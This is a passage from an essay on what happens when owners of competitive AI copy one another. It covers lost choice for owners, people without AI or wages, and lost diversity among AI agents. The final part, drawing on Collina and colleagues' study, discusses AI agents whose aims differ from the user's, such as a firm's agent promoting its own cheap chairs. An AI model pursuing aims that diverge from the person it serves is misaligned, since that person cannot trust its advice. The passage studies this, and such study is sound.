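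| Both reinvest, then returns fall and property is safe | Yes | Yes | Later, if P still wants them |
| Both accept the parks deal | Yes | Within the deal | Yes |

In the first row, P has lost something that records of wealth or market share would not show. Assadi's account of the spread of farming describes a similar loss. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Those who copied the farmers could keep their land, but they gave up the way of life they had been defending. Early farmers were also less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

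An owner who keeps a real choice may still use it badly. P, for example, might build its parks where no one wants to walk. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the same problem for the future as a whole. It starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value possible. It argues that people could still reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers learned to build aircraft although very few arrangements of metal can fly. But owners must be free to pursue such a goal, and P isn't free while every dollar it diverts from competing weakens its position against rivals.

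### People who own no competitive AI

Under Taylor's theorem, perfect copying protects only existing shares. Suppose that ten of a town's hundred families own all the competitive AI, in equal parts. If they copy one another perfectly, each can expect to keep its tenth, and the other ninety families can expect to remain without a share. Those families could download a free model, but they would have little computing power to run it and no business for it to manage.

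Copying among owners may make things worse for people who live by their work. If only Firm A replaces its sales staff with agents, the staff can look for jobs at the three other firms, but not once those firms have copied Firm A. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive at almost everything in the long run. He adds that human values could still compete if AIs worked on people's behalf, much as parents who can't fight can hire a guard to protect their children. But hiring a guard takes money, and people with no wages and no AI earning for them would depend on what owners chose to give them or what governments taxed and shared out.

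These people gain as customers while they have something to spend. When the three desk sellers copied one another until none made a profit, buyers got desks at cost. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested more broadly that markets reward AIs for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets give more weight to the demands of people with more power and resources.

People who use AI without owning it may also benefit from differences between its suppliers. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a person who consults several AIs, none of whose aims quite match the person's own. The person can still gain from competition among the AIs if some weighted mixture of their aims comes close to the person's. For example, a buyer might care equally about a chair's price and strength, while one firm's agent promotes cheap chairs and another's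 promotes strong ones. An equal mixture of the two agents' aims matches the buyer's. If the second firm copies the first firm's agent, aims included, both agents promote cheap chairs and no mixture of their aims gives any weight to strength. Collina and colleagues find that the mixture condition becomes easier to meet as more diverse models become available, so copying that makes agents alike could remove this benefit.
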